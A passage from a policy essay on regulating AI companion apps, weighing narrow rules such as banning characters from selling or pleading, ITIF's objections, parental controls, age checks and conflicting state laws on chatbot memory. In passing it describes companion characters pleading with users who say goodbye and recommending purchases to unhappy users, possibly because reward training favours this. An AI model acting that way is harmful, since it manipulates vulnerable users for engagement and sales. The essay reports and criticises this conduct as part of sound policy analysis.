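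A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could prohibit companies from rewarding a model for a user's purchases or for anything the user does after saying goodbye. Inspectors could ask for the list of training signals and check whether the reward model scores pleading replies more highly. If it did, the company would have to explain why, even if nobody there had intended the model to plead.

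Legislators could also stop characters from selling. The app could still sell subscriptions and virtual rings, but in a separate shop where no character asks for them or reacts to the purchase. This follows Figueroa's proposal to separate commercial exchanges from the rest of a conversation. Such a rule would have prevented Soul's AI boyfriend from recommending a virtual ice cream to an unhappy user, and Replika's avatar from appearing behind the subscription offer. Companies would lose some sales, mostly those that depended on a character asking. The rule would do little for a subscriber who can't bear to cancel, so characters would have to be kept off the cancellation screen as well.

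Neither rule would need to define dependency, and both could apply to adults without restricting what they talk about. A spending cap and a running total could be added to the same shop. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law, may be a better place for them than the KIDS Act. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, examines the business logic of emotional connection and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act. Morrison Foerster reports that EU consumer authorities have also begun coordinated action over virtual currencies in games, which are similar to the coins that companion apps sell.

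### The case against strict rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, accepts that recent suicides show a need for some regulation. But its report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that legislators are copying policies that failed on social media. In Ambrose's view, bans cut children off from useful tools, and checking everybody's age inconveniences adults and forces chatbots to collect more personal information. The report also opposes time limits, warning labels and what it calls the "addiction" narrative.

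Ambrose would instead let parents mark a child's device once, when they set it up, so that apps and websites can identify the user as a child. Parents could then limit time or switch off rewards and notifications. The report also supports disclosure of paid content, more research, and rules on conversations about suicide. The device setting would collect less information than an age check in every app, and it could be switched on before there is agreement on what dependency means.

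Parental controls depend on parents knowing what their children do. In a YouGov survey described in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 40% of French children aged 11 and 12 said they used general AI tools at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Of the children that age who used AI, 14% said they confided in it. Many of the parents who would most need the controls may not realise it. *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (Weiner, 2026) makes the more basic objection that laws have to deal with emotionally engaging design itself. Parental controls also do nothing for adults.

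Ambrose has a point about addiction. The trials found few people close to dependent, so a law that treated every heavy user as an addict would probably be wrong about most of them. But a ban on characters pleading or selling doesn't depend on users being diagnosed as addicted, just as a spending cap on a phone line didn't.

Age checks have critics outside the industry too. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that Agustín Reyna, director of the European Consumer Organisation, said they are not a "silver bullet" and raise privacy problems. Australian teenagers have found ways around their country's social media age limit. New York's law reduces the privacy risk by requiring companies to delete the information immediately after the check, unless the law requires them to keep it. Companies must also offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps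 the user anonymous to them. Even so, people who use a companion to discuss their sexuality or an abusive partner may be especially unwilling to prove who they are.

Broad rules could also take away help that people value. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told New York that its law could restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vague wording raises free-speech concerns. The group has a commercial interest in the outcome, but it is right that the wording is vague, as the flattery example shows. A rule that made every companion cold would take something away from users who find relief from loneliness or grief in one, though a rule against pleading at the end of a conversation probably wouldn't.

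Ambrose's last major objection is that nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with a patchwork of requirements. Some differences, such as how often to show a notice, are only a nuisance, but differences over memory are more serious. Tobey and colleagues report that Oregon's law requires additional intervention, based on clinical practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. If such a user returns the next night, the chatbot can respond properly only if it remembers the first conversation. In New York, the same chatbot may not use a minor's earlier disclosures about mental health, with no exception for emergencies.

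A company could obey both laws by changing the chatbot's memory according to where the user is, but a suicidal teenager in New York would then get the less informed response. New York's legislature could fix this by adopting the safety exception in the EU proposal.
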